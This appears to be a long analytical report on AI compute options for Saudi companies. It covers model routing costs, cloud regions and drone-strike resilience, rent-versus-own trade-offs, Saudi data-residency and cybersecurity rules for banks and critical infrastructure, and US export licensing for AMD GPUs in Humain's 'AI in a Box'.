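Routing can save a lot of money if cheaper models do most of the work well enough. According to *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026), mid-tier models offer 90% of the best models' capability for a sixth of the cost. If a company moved 80% of its work from the best models to mid-tier ones, its bill would fall to a third. If a tenth of the moved work then failed, and the company noticed the failures and repeated that work on the best model, the bill would be 41% of the original.

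Amin aims to offer the world's lowest-cost AI token, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform*. Without a published price, nobody can check whether Humain is close. The cost of a finished task is a more useful measure for customers, since a weak model may need several attempts.

Amin expected to complete the platform within a couple of months. HUMAIN Node appears to be part of it, because Middle East AI News (2026) describes Node as a step towards an open marketplace for models. But Humain does not yet appear to have announced that automatic routing works. A company that wants routing now can buy a machine that includes it, such as Instinct Coder.

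### Amazon's Saudi region

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its Saudi region in March 2024 and plans to invest more than $5.3 billion in it. A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs together in one area. On 31 August 2026, Amazon said the region was on track to launch in December. ifynx's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026) reports that it had not opened by 28 November, and AWS does not appear to have announced an opening since. The region is not late yet, but a company that schedules a project around it before AWS confirms it is open risks a delay.

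AWS will sell AI models in Saudi Arabia through Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers over one connection. In other regions, these include closed models such as Anthropic's Claude. Humain's ALLaM is due to join Bedrock "soon". AWS has not published a list of models for the Saudi region, and Bedrock can send requests for some models to data centres in other regions. A customer that needs its data to stay in the kingdom should therefore ask which models run entirely inside it.

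AWS and Humain also plan a separate "AI Zone" with up to 50 megawatts of capacity by 2028. It will use both Nvidia GPUs and Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, but will come too late for a company choosing a system now.

Saudi companies can also rent from Amazon's competitors. Google has had a region in Dammam since 2023 and sells access to it through a local company, CNTXT. Oracle has regions in Jeddah and Riyadh. Microsoft promised to open one in Dammam in November 2026, but its list of regions still marked it "coming soon" on 28 November. A company that already keeps its records with one of these providers may find it easiest to rent AI there too, if the models it wants are available in the Saudi region.

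### Aramco Digital's own system

Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology subsidiary, has run a DeepSeek model in its own data centres in Dammam since February 2025. Middle East AI News reports that Aramco uses it to improve sustainability, increase production and predict the condition of equipment, but gives no measured results. Fortune (2025) reports that Aramco has been vocal about using DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a company can run one without sending any data to China.

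Aramco's size makes it a poor guide for a mid-sized manufacturer. Suppose a system that predicts breakdowns costs $1 million a year, including staff, and each breakdown it prevents saves $100,000. If it prevents one breakdown a year for every 200 machines, a company with 20,000 machines saves $10 million a year, while one with 400 machines saves only $200,000. The smaller company could buy a cheaper system, but it would still have to connect the system to its sensors and maintenance records, and that work does not shrink in proportion to the number of machines.

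The larger company would also learn sooner whether the system worked. After a year, it would have about 100 prevented breakdowns to study, while the manufacturer would have two, which could easily be due to luck.

Aramco plans to use Humain's services in its industrial operations, even though it has data centres, engineers and enough money to survive a failed project. A manufacturer without those advantages has more reason to rent, at least until it knows which tasks are worth automating.

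### The March 2026 drone strikes

In early March 2026, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Hancock describes this as the first military attack to directly target and disrupt a major US technology company's data centres. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and expected the recovery to be "prolonged" because of the physical damage.

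AWS had designed both regions to survive the loss of a building. Each has three "availability zones", which AWS describes as isolated, physically separate parts of the region, each with one or more data centres. A customer can run copies of an application in several zones, so that the others take over if one fails. This works well for a fire or a power cut, but an attacker can hit several zones at once. If two of three equally busy zones fail, the third needs enough capacity for three times its usual load.

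Moving to another region takes more preparation. The customer needs a recent copy of its data there, and must start its applications on the new servers and then redirect its users. If it copies its data once a night, it can lose up to a day's work.

The model is easy to move because the same file works anywhere, but the documents it searches need regular copying. The new region also needs free GPUs. If two clusters of equal size are each 90% full and one fails, the other has room for only a ninth of the displaced work. Humain's high utilisation would be a problem in such an emergency, so its customers should ask whether their contracts reserve capacity at a second site.

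A company that relies on one shared site can lose its AI service for months if that site is seriously damaged. Using several regions reduces the risk. If each of two sites has a 2% chance of a long outage in a given year, and the outages are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.04%. The real chance is higher because a war can damage both sites, as the damage in both the UAE and Bahrain showed.

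A backup outside the Gulf would be safer from a regional war, but some companies may not be legally allowed to send their data there. Oracle would suit such a company better than AWS because it has two Saudi regions more than 800 km apart, while AWS will have only one region in the kingdom, with three zones.

A machine in a company's own building keeps working when a distant data centre fails or the internet connection goes down. A furniture factory is also less likely to be attacked than a large US data centre. But an oil facility may be attacked too, as Aramco's Abqaiq plant was in 2019.

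For most owners, ordinary faults are a bigger danger than drones. A company with one server has no second zone, so a broken power supply or an air-conditioning leak can stop all its AI work. It should keep an encrypted copy of its data elsewhere and arrange in advance to rent GPUs if the machine fails. With those precautions, owning can be safer than relying on a single data centre. A well-prepared service in two distant regions is probably more reliable than either.

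### When to rent and when to own

A company just starting with AI is usually better off renting. It can compare ALLaM, humain-m3 and several other models before deciding how large a model it needs, and switch to a stronger one, open or closed, when one comes out.

The provider also repairs hardware and updates software. A company that wanted its own engineer on duty at all times would need at least five, because a week has 168 hours and each engineer works about 40. Few mid-sized manufacturers could justify that. They could limit repairs to office hours, but then a fault on a Thursday evening might leave them without AI until Sunday.

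Owning the hardware makes sense for a company that needs more control than a provider will give it. A bank that has spent six months testing a model may want to keep that version for years, but a provider of hosted models may replace or withdraw it. The bank could avoid that problem by renting GPUs and installing its own model, but its data would still be on someone else's computers.

Steady use can also justify a purchase, but only at very high volume. The newer AMD machine in the break-even example must process about 180 billion tokens a year to match the price of a hosted open-weight model. At 600 tokens a page, that is more than 800,000 pages every day of the year. An insurer that processes claims around the clock might reach that volume.

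Companies have the clearest reason to own their hardware where the internet connection is poor. Workers at a remote oil site, for example, may need to search repair manuals when the satellite link is down and they cannot reach a rented service. A company with such sites should compare AI in a Box with ordinary AMD and Nvidia servers and test each with the network cable unplugged, because some software stops working when it cannot check its licence over the internet.

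## Saudi rules on where company data may be processed

No general Saudi law requires every company to process its data inside the country, and none of the main rules requires a company to run AI in its own building. Banks and operators of critical systems have much less choice about where they process data than an ordinary manufacturer does, so the legal case for a machine like AI in a Box varies across its target industries.

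Four Saudi regulators affect where companies may process data. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) enforces the law on personal data. The central bank (SAMA) supervises banks. The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) issues security rules called controls. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates cloud providers.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Where data may go | Who must approve | Highest fine |
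|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data law | Anyone who handles personal data in the kingdom, or residents' data from abroad | Abroad, under conditions | Usually nobody in advance | 5 million riyals ($1.3 million) |
| SAMA's cloud and outsourcing rules | Banks and other financial firms | In principle, only to clouds in Saudi Arabia | SAMA | None in the rules themselves |
| NCA's essential and cloud controls | State bodies, their companies, critical infrastructure, and the clouds that serve them | Left to SDAIA's data office | Depends on the data | 25 million riyals ($6.7 million) |
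| NCA's critical-systems controls | Owners and operators of critical systems | The owner's premises or an approved Saudi cloud | Nobody in advance, but NCA audits | 25 million riyals |
| NCA's private-sector controls | Most other companies with at least six employees | No general limit apparent | Nobody in advance | 25 million riyals |
| CST's cloud rules | Cloud providers | Depends on the class of data | CST, for the provider | 25 million riyals |

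### Personal data

The *Personal Data Protection Law* (2024) covers all processing of personal data in the kingdom, and processing of residents' data by companies abroad, including AI services with no Saudi office. It covers data about a bank's customers or a factory's employees, but not pump readings or chair designs unless they identify somebody. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the law applies whether a company uses personal data to train, fine-tune or only run a model.

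A company can send personal data abroad if it has a purpose the law permits, sends no more than it needs and makes sure the data stay protected. The current transfer rules took effect on 1 September 2024, according to PwC's *Summary of the Data Transfer Regulations*. The older transfer rules still circulate together with *The Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023), so buyers may want to check the date of any copy.

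Sending data abroad would be simplest if SDAIA had listed the destination as safe, but it had published no such list by mid-2025, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Economy Policy and SDAIA's Role*. Without a list, a company normally needs one of three safeguards: standard contract clauses, binding rules within a group of companies, or an accreditation certificate. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority issued rules* (2026) records that SDAIA issued its rules for these certificates only in February 2026. The standard clauses require the foreign recipient to follow Saudi data law and accept Saudi jurisdiction, according to Batic Firm's *The New Saudi Data Transfer Regulations*. A large AI company may refuse to sign them for a small customer.

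Most violations carry a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals. Someone who discloses sensitive data to cause harm or for personal benefit can get two years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Saudi Arabia*. The news site Akhbaar24 reported in June 2026 that SDAIA had fined or warned organisations for marketing to people without consent, failing to report leaks within 72 hours and failing to appoint a data protection officer.

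### Banks

SAMA's rules come closest to requiring that data stay in the country. SAMA's *Cloud Computing* (2017), which is still in force, requires a bank to get SAMA's approval before using a cloud service or signing the contract. In principle, the bank should use only clouds located in Saudi Arabia, and it needs explicit approval to use one abroad.

The contract must let the bank audit the provider, and the provider must return the bank's data and permanently delete its own copy when the contract ends. The provider may not use the data for other purposes, which would rule out training its own models on it. None of these requirements apply to a bank's internal cloud, so a bank that runs its own AI server does not need this approval.

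SAMA has separate rules for outsourcing, which its *Related Regulations and "No Objections" Requirements* (2019) lists as in force. Under SAMA's *Outsourcing Forms* (2021), a bank that asks SAMA not to object to an outsourcing contract must submit the draft contract, a legal opinion confirming that SAMA can inspect the work, and, if the task is a core activity, a risk assessment. If the provider is abroad, the bank must also explain why it did not choose one in the kingdom.

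Neither the cloud rule nor the form sets a fine, but SAMA can refuse a project, which may worry a large bank more than a fine of 5 million riyals would. Even if SAMA does not object, the bank remains liable for any violation.

### Oil companies and other critical infrastructure

The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Essential Cybersecurity Controls* (2024) bind government bodies, their companies, and private companies that own, operate or host critical national infrastructure. They bind Aramco both as a state-controlled company and as an operator of such infrastructure. It is less clear whether they bind a manufacturer in which the state owns a small stake. Bird & Bird's *KSA* criticises the authority for not settling this when it revised the controls.

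The previous version required these organisations to store their information in Saudi Arabia. NCA deleted that rule in 2024, along with similar rules for cloud providers in its *Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2024), so sellers who still cite them are out of date. NCA transferred the question of whether foreign hosting is acceptable to SDAIA's National Data Management Office and told organisations to consult that office before acting. The office's policies are aimed mainly at government data, according to vision2030.pages.dev, an anonymous and therefore weak source. They also affect banks, which must confirm on SAMA's outsourcing form that they comply.

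Critical systems have much stricter rules. The National Cybersecurity Authority's (NCA's) *Critical Systems Cybersecurity Controls* (2019) require the owner to host every technical part of such a system on its own premises or in a cloud run by a government body or a compliant Saudi company. The controls don't define a "Saudi company", so a buyer should ask NCA whether the local subsidiary of a foreign cloud provider counts. NCA's website still listed a guide to these controls in May 2026.

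A company decides which of its systems are critical using NCA's criteria, which include a risk to life, harm to a vital sector, losses above 0.01% of GDP (roughly $120 million) and harm to services used by more than 5% of the population (about 1.8 million people). A chat assistant that searches repair manuals probably meets none of them, but a model that can change the pressure in a pipeline probably meets the first, because a mistake could kill someone.

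For a critical system, the controls also ban remote access from outside the kingdom and require the owner to use Saudi companies for outsourced services. Humain could maintain such a system, but an AMD engineer in California could not log in to fix a GPU. The owner must keep an internal system off the internet unless people outside the organisation have a strong need to reach it. An on-site machine suits these rules if its software works without an internet connection.

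These rules make it harder to start with a small trial. One control bans moving a critical system's data out of its production environment. Another allows the data to be used elsewhere if it is strictly protected, for example by masking names and values. The two controls seem to conflict, so an oil company that wants to copy a year of pipeline readings to a test server should ask NCA first.

### Manufacturers and other private companies

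An ordinary furniture factory has the most freedom. Since 28 December 2025, it has had to follow a newer set of NCA controls for private companies outside critical infrastructure. According to Mrad and Bardawil (2026), in *Saudi Arabia Issues New Non-CNI Cybersecurity Controls for the Private Sector*, the controls divide companies into large ones, with at least 250 full-time employees or revenue above 200 million riyals ($53 million), and smaller ones, with 6 to 249 employees.

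The controls are mandatory for both groups, according to CMS's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia issues new Cybersecurity Controls for the Private Sector*. Companies must check their suppliers' security and include security requirements in supplier contracts. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia cybersecurity controls for private entities* advises companies to focus on access, monitoring and incident handling. The controls govern how a system is secured and do not appear to restrict which country it runs in. A factory could therefore send designs that contain no personal data to a model hosted abroad, if its contracts with customers allow it.

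NCA gained clear powers to punish violations of its controls in December 2024. It can suspend services or licences, impose fines of up to 25 million riyals and publish its decision at the violator's expense, according to Manro and Shooter's *Saudi Arabia*. A company has 60 days to appeal. The penalty for a typical violation is still uncertain. NCA consulted the public on a scale of penalties in June and July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Classification of cybersecurity violations and their corresponding penalties* (2026) lists the document as still under review.

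### Data classes in the cloud

Cloud rules also depend on how sensitive the data are. NCA's cloud controls use four levels: top secret (Level 1), secret (Level 2), confidential (Level 3) and public (Level 4). The customer has to know the level of its data before choosing a provider. It should ask for that level by name, not number, because Singapore's cloud standard numbers its levels in the opposite order, so a foreign seller's "Level 1" certificate may be for the least sensitive data.

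These classes come mainly from government practice. SAMA's rules and the personal data law protect a private bank's customer complaints, although these are not state secrets. A contractor that handles ministry documents must follow the ministry's classification, even if it is a small private company.

CST regulates the providers, so a customer should ask which classes of data a provider's CST registration covers. A provider that violates the communications law can temporarily lose its licence or be fined up to 25 million riyals, according to Saudi Gazette.

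### Three meanings of "sovereign"

Sellers often use "sovereign" for three different promises. The law treats them very differently.

| Promise | Who is legally required to keep it |
|---|---|
| Data stay in the country | Banks that use a cloud, unless SAMA approves otherwise; owners of critical systems, in effect; some holders of government data |
| Data stay in the company's building | Nobody, under these rules |
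| No foreign party can reach the data | Nobody in full; owners of critical systems come closest |

A product can fulfil one of these promises but not another. If a US company runs a data centre in Riyadh, the data stays in the country, but the company's engineers abroad might be able to log in. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US courts can also order US providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Even a server in a bank's basement can be accessed from abroad if a contractor there maintains it.

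Even the controls on critical systems, which ban access from abroad and require Saudi contractors, do not require Saudi-made chips or software. The US government therefore keeps some influence over the hardware through its export rules.

A buyer should ask a seller which of the three promises it is making and put that promise in the contract. For the third promise, the contract should name everyone who can log in, the country each person works from and the courts that can give them orders.

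### Example: a bank that wants AI to read complaints

Suppose a Saudi bank receives 10,000 complaints a month and wants a model to sort them and draft replies. The complaints contain names and account numbers, and some contain sensitive data, such as a customer's explanation that they missed a payment because they were ill.

Before choosing a system, the bank should remove any data that isn't needed to draft a reply. It can replace account numbers with codes and restore them after the model has drafted the reply. This reduces the harm from a leak, but the data law usually still applies to the complaints. For instance, a complaint about a loan to the only pharmacy in a small town identifies the owner even without a name.

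| Requirement | Foreign service | Cloud in Saudi Arabia | Bank's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMA's cloud approval | Explicit approval for use abroad | Before signing | Not for an internal cloud |
| SAMA's non-objection to outsourcing | Probably | Probably | Only if a contractor does the work |
| Conditions for sending personal data abroad | Yes | Only if data or support go abroad | Only if data or support go abroad |
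| Lawful use, security and records | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The foreign service is the hardest to get approved. The bank would have to explain to SAMA why it did not choose a provider in the kingdom, which is difficult when several companies already rent out AI computing there. Its best argument might be that only the foreign model could handle the complaints accurately, supported by a test on invented complaints. It would also need a safeguard for the data transfer and a provider willing to accept audits. The bank must also state on SAMA's form whether the outsourced task involves receiving or processing customer complaints, and give details if it does.

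A cloud in Saudi Arabia avoids the transfer rules only if all storage, support and processing stay in the country. The bank should check where the provider keeps backups, where its support staff work and whether it sends requests to another country when its local GPUs are busy. Even if everything stays in Saudi Arabia, SAMA must approve the service and the form's question about complaints applies.

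If the bank uses its own machine, it doesn't need the cloud approval. If its own staff run the system, it probably avoids the outsourcing procedure too. But if Humain or another company manages the machine, the bank may still be outsourcing, even though the server is in its building. The bank can settle this with SAMA before signing a maintenance contract.

### Duties that remain on premises

Even though the bank owns the machine, it is still limited in how it may use the complaints. Customers wrote to get a problem solved, so sorting their complaints and drafting replies fits the original purpose. Using the same text to reduce their credit limits would serve a different purpose, so the bank would need a separate legal basis.

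Sending them offers would also be risky. Marketing by WhatsApp, text message or email already requires consent, according to iFynx's *Saudi PDPL Marketing Consent in 2026* (2026). A draft that SDAIA published in October, which is not yet in force, would also require companies to keep proof of consent and delete data when a customer withdraws consent.

The bank must also control its own employees' access to the data. If the model can search every complaint, a branch employee might ask it about a neighbour's debts. The search software should check each employee's permissions before it gives any text to the model. NCA's essential controls, which probably apply to the large banks, require that people can access only the data they need for their work and that administrators use more than a password to log in.

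These organisations must keep security logs for at least 12 months, or 18 for critical systems. The logs should record who used the model and when. If they also contain the full text of every complaint, they become a second store of personal data that the bank has to protect and eventually delete.

Customer data is harder to delete if the bank has used it to fine-tune the model. If a customer asks the bank to erase a complaint, the bank can remove it from a searchable archive in seconds. But if the complaint was in the training examples, the model may have memorised part of it, and the bank might have to retrain the model to be sure it was gone. Keeping personal data in a searchable archive is therefore usually safer than fine-tuning on it.

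If complaints leak, the bank has 72 hours to report the leak, just as it would if it used a cloud service. According to Mondaq, banks also report on their compliance with the data law twice a year and deal with SDAIA through SAMA. They can organise this work using the AI risk framework that SDAIA launched in July 2026. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes it as guidance for government and private organisations on finding, assessing and monitoring AI risks.

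## US export licences for AI chips in Saudi Arabia

AMD needs a US government licence to send its current Instinct GPUs to Saudi Arabia, and a licence that covers Humain may not cover the companies that buy AI in a Box. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences. It began restricting AI chip exports in October 2022, mainly to keep the chips from China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips through those countries.

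US export rules continue to apply to a chip after its first sale. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end user or end use within the same foreign country. They also cover some chips made abroad with US technology, so they can apply to AMD's GPUs even though most are made in Taiwan. A controlled GPU remains controlled when it is built into a server.

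| Event | What US rules call it |
|---|---|
| AMD's supplier ships GPUs from Taiwan to Humain in Riyadh | Re-export |
| Humain sells a server to a bank in Jeddah | In-country transfer |
| The bank sells the used server to a Saudi insurer | In-country transfer |
| A factory sends its server to a branch in Bahrain | Re-export |

### Which chips need a licence

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

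*TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation*

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a. Chips with a lower TPP can also fall into this class if their performance is high relative to their area.

"Dense" means that the chip does every multiplication. Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a model, which can double their speed, and their makers often advertise this higher figure. BIS counts only the dense speed. It multiplies that speed by the bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so the result is about the same at any precision.

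AMD gives the MI350P, the card that fits into standard servers, a speed of 4,600 trillion operations a second at 4 bits. This appears to be the dense figure, because it is half the dense speed of the MI350X, the chip AMD halved to make the card. The card's TPP is therefore:

*4,600 × 4 = 18,400*

That is nearly four times the limit. Even if AMD's figure included skipped zeros, the dense speed would be about 2,300 and the TPP 9,200, still almost twice the limit.

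| GPU | Dense speed, in trillions | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI350P | 4,600 at 4 bits | 18,400 | 3.8 times |
| MI325X | About 2,600 at 8 bits | About 20,800 | 4.3 times |
| MI355X | About 5,000 at 8 bits | About 40,000 | 8.3 times |

The limit applies to each chip, so a customer cannot avoid it by buying a box with one GPU instead of eight. Dividing an MI350P into four parts doesn't help either. Each part would have a TPP of 4,600, just under the limit, but BIS counts the whole chip.

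If AI in a Box used a much weaker GPU, the chip might fall into a lower class, 3A090.b, which also requires a licence for export to Saudi Arabia. A 2024 rule in the Federal Register created an exception that lets sellers ship some less sensitive chips to countries like Saudi Arabia without applying for a licence or notifying BIS, but none of the three GPUs in the table is likely to qualify.

### Saudi Arabia's country group

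BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups. Its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Saudi Arabia in Group B, which makes some licence exceptions available, but also in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which concerns missile technology. The kingdom was already in both D groups in the 2011 version of the list, long before the United States controlled AI chips.

The relevant country group for AI in a Box is D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia. Advanced chips need a licence for export to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, which get easier treatment. Israel, for example, is exempt because it is in A:6 as well as D:4. Saudi Arabia is in neither A:5 nor A:6, so it has no such exemption.

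The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the withdrawal restored the earlier licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This made little difference to Saudi Arabia, because chip exports there needed a licence throughout.

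### The approval for Humain

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, an AI company in the UAE, to buy advanced American chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* puts the limit at "the equivalent of up to 35,000" Nvidia GB300s. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the limit applies to each company.

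Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department has not published. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, Mohammed Soliman urged the department to publish them so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what to plan for. Soliman also wanted a clear timeline from approval to delivery, because newer AI chips soon outperform older ones.

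Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would provide about 70 megawatts, just over 2% of the 3 gigawatts Humain plans to have by 2030. Humain will therefore need approval for many more chips. If GPUs for AI in a Box count towards the same limit, every box Humain sells leaves fewer chips for its data centres.

It is unclear whether the approval covers AMD's chips. The statement names only Nvidia's, but "equivalent" suggests that Humain can buy other chips up to the same total performance. If BIS compares chips by TPP and counts each GB300 as one GPU with a TPP of about 60,000, the limit would be a total TPP of 2.1 billion. That would be enough for about 52,000 MI355X GPUs, and the 13,000 AMD GPUs that Tareq Amin planned for 2026 would use a quarter of it.

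The live MI355X cluster is better evidence that AMD has some kind of permission, because an MI355X needs a licence to enter Saudi Arabia. But that permission could be a separate licence that covers only Humain's data centre. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot look up the licence.

### Machines handed to customers

No public document appears to settle whether Humain can use its approval to supply machines to other companies. The Commerce Department's statement does not mention Humain's customers. The answer probably depends on who will use the GPUs and where.

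| How the customer gets the system | Who is probably the end user | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Rents GPUs in Humain's data centre | Humain | A Saudi customer needs no licence of its own |
| Has a server on its site that Humain owns and runs | Humain, the customer or both | Humain should ask BIS |
| Buys the server | The customer | A licence has to cover that customer |

Renting is simplest because BIS has held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, a position it repeated in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A bank that rents 32 GPUs from Humain never receives the chips, but a bank that buys a server with one GPU becomes the end user of a controlled item.

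The security conditions could be a bigger problem than the licence itself. Humain can spread the cost of guards, cameras and access records at one data centre over thousands of GPUs. If a furniture factory needed the same measures for one server, and they cost $100,000 a year, it would spend more on security than many small servers cost. BIS might accept lighter conditions for such a small machine, but there is no public sign of what it would require.

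The application procedure also suits large orders better. An applicant for a licence for advanced chips must submit a purchase order or similar contract and state the chips' total TPP, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. BIS then generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. A data centre that wants 1,000 GPUs can easily meet these requirements. If Humain wanted to keep 50 boxes in stock, each with four MI350P cards, it could order the 200 cards and report a total TPP of 3.68 million, but it could not yet name the companies that would use them. If BIS asks for those names, Humain may have to find each customer before it applies, and the customer would then have to wait for the licence.

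Neither Humain nor AMD has said that export licences are why there is no delivery date. Still, a buyer should not pay in full until it knows which licence covers its machine. If it plans to use the server for three years, a six-month wait after paying would take up a sixth of that time, while newer chips come out.

Some Saudi companies may be unable to buy the system. BIS also requires a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS normally refuses these applications. The Saudi factory of a Chinese manufacturer would therefore probably have to rent or pay per token instead. A joint venture between a Saudi and a Chinese company should find out early which of them BIS would treat as the parent.

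The rules also reduce a server's resale value. Owners in China can resell their packaged machines after a failed trial, but a Saudi owner might need US permission for the new end user, which would limit the number of buyers and slow the sale. Humain could help by promising to buy the machine back at an agreed price, if its own licence allows it.

Before signing, a buyer should ask Humain to state in writing which licence covers the sale, which conditions apply to the buyer, who applies for permission if the machine moves, and whether the buyer gets a refund if BIS refuses. US rules require the licence holder to tell other parties about the conditions that apply to them, so Humain should be able to disclose the buyer's conditions even if it keeps the rest of the licence private.

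### How the UAE got easier access

On 10 July 2026, the United States gave some organisations in the UAE access to advanced chips without a licence. It moved the country from export-control Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. That would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept it for everyone not on a list of approved recipients, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

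| Approved recipients | Limits |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it or they "become US companies" |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Includes their subsidiaries |

Other organisations can apply to join the list. BIS has promised to decide within 30 days, but Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that BIS has not specified what an application should contain.

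In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects this rule to be the template if other Gulf countries get similar treatment. A Saudi rule on the same terms would help Humain's data centres much more than AI in a Box, because the UAE exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. If Humain were on a Saudi list, it could equip its own data centres without applying for licences, but a bank that bought a server would have to be on the list too. Aramco would not qualify automatically either, because the exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned companies. A 30-day decision for each customer might still be faster than getting an ordinary licence.

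BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's own export controls and the US export officer stationed there, who works with local authorities. Saudi Arabia would probably need to offer something similar. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also connects the decision with a political factor, the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran.

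The UAE rule has critics in Congress. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a UAE state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about its national security risks. A Saudi exemption could face similar opposition, and a later administration could withdraw it.

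### Changes since September 2026

The United States does not appear to have changed Saudi Arabia's status since AI in a Box was launched. The main new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on illegally. Saudi Arabia is not on that list, but BIS already required licences for chips going there, so its absence is weak evidence that BIS trusts Saudi buyers more.

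The rule also closes part of the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS set the limit at a total TPP of 12 million, or about 300 MI355X GPUs. The systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts are exempt.

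This limit matters little for AI in a Box, because a server with eight MI355X GPUs has a total TPP of only 320,000. It matters more for Humain's data centres, where the 13,000 GPUs planned for 2026 would have a total TPP of 520 million. Renting just over 2% of them to Chinese companies would reach the limit. Humain already works with one Chinese company, MiniMax, which built Humain's humain-m3 model. The rule does not appear to stop Saudi companies from running Chinese models for their own work, since the computing then serves the Saudi company.

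BIS warned that it may downgrade a country, or restrict its imports, if the country tolerates evasion. A few dishonest buyers could therefore make it harder for every Saudi company to get chips, which gives Humain a reason to choose its customers carefully.

### Whether the United States should allow wider sales

Supporters of wider sales want other countries to build their AI on American technology. A company that writes its software for ROCm or CUDA will find it expensive to switch to Chinese chips later, and the United States can attach conditions to the chips it licenses. Soliman argues that clear, standard rules would encourage emerging markets to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones. BIS shares this aim in principle. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to promoting the worldwide use of its technology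 for legitimate business.

The argument may be stronger for small machines than for large data centres. A Saudi factory that has to wait months for an American server might buy a smaller packaged machine from China instead. A company that wants thousands of fast GPUs would find it much harder to replace AMD or Nvidia.

Customers who buy American chips may still use Chinese AI models. Aramco Digital runs a DeepSeek model, and Humain chose a Chinese company to build humain-m3. Supporters of the exports can reply that chips give the United States more influence than models do, because BIS can refuse to license the next order but nobody can recall a downloaded model.

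The main argument against wider sales is that some chips will end up in China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that a Chinese company called Megaspeed was involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Small machines could make smuggling harder to notice. An inspector can visit one data centre with 13,000 GPUs in a day or two. If those GPUs were split among 1,625 companies with eight each, an inspector visiting two companies each working day would need more than three years to see them all.

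Inspectors could check a random sample of servers instead of visiting every site. A smuggler would need 38 of those 1,625 servers to collect a total TPP of 12 million, the amount BIS considers significant for rented computing. If inspectors checked 100 servers at random, they would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 38 missing. They would have only a 6% chance of noticing the loss of a single server, but its eight GPUs would be of little use for training an advanced model. However, by the time inspectors discover that GPUs are missing, the chips may already be in China.

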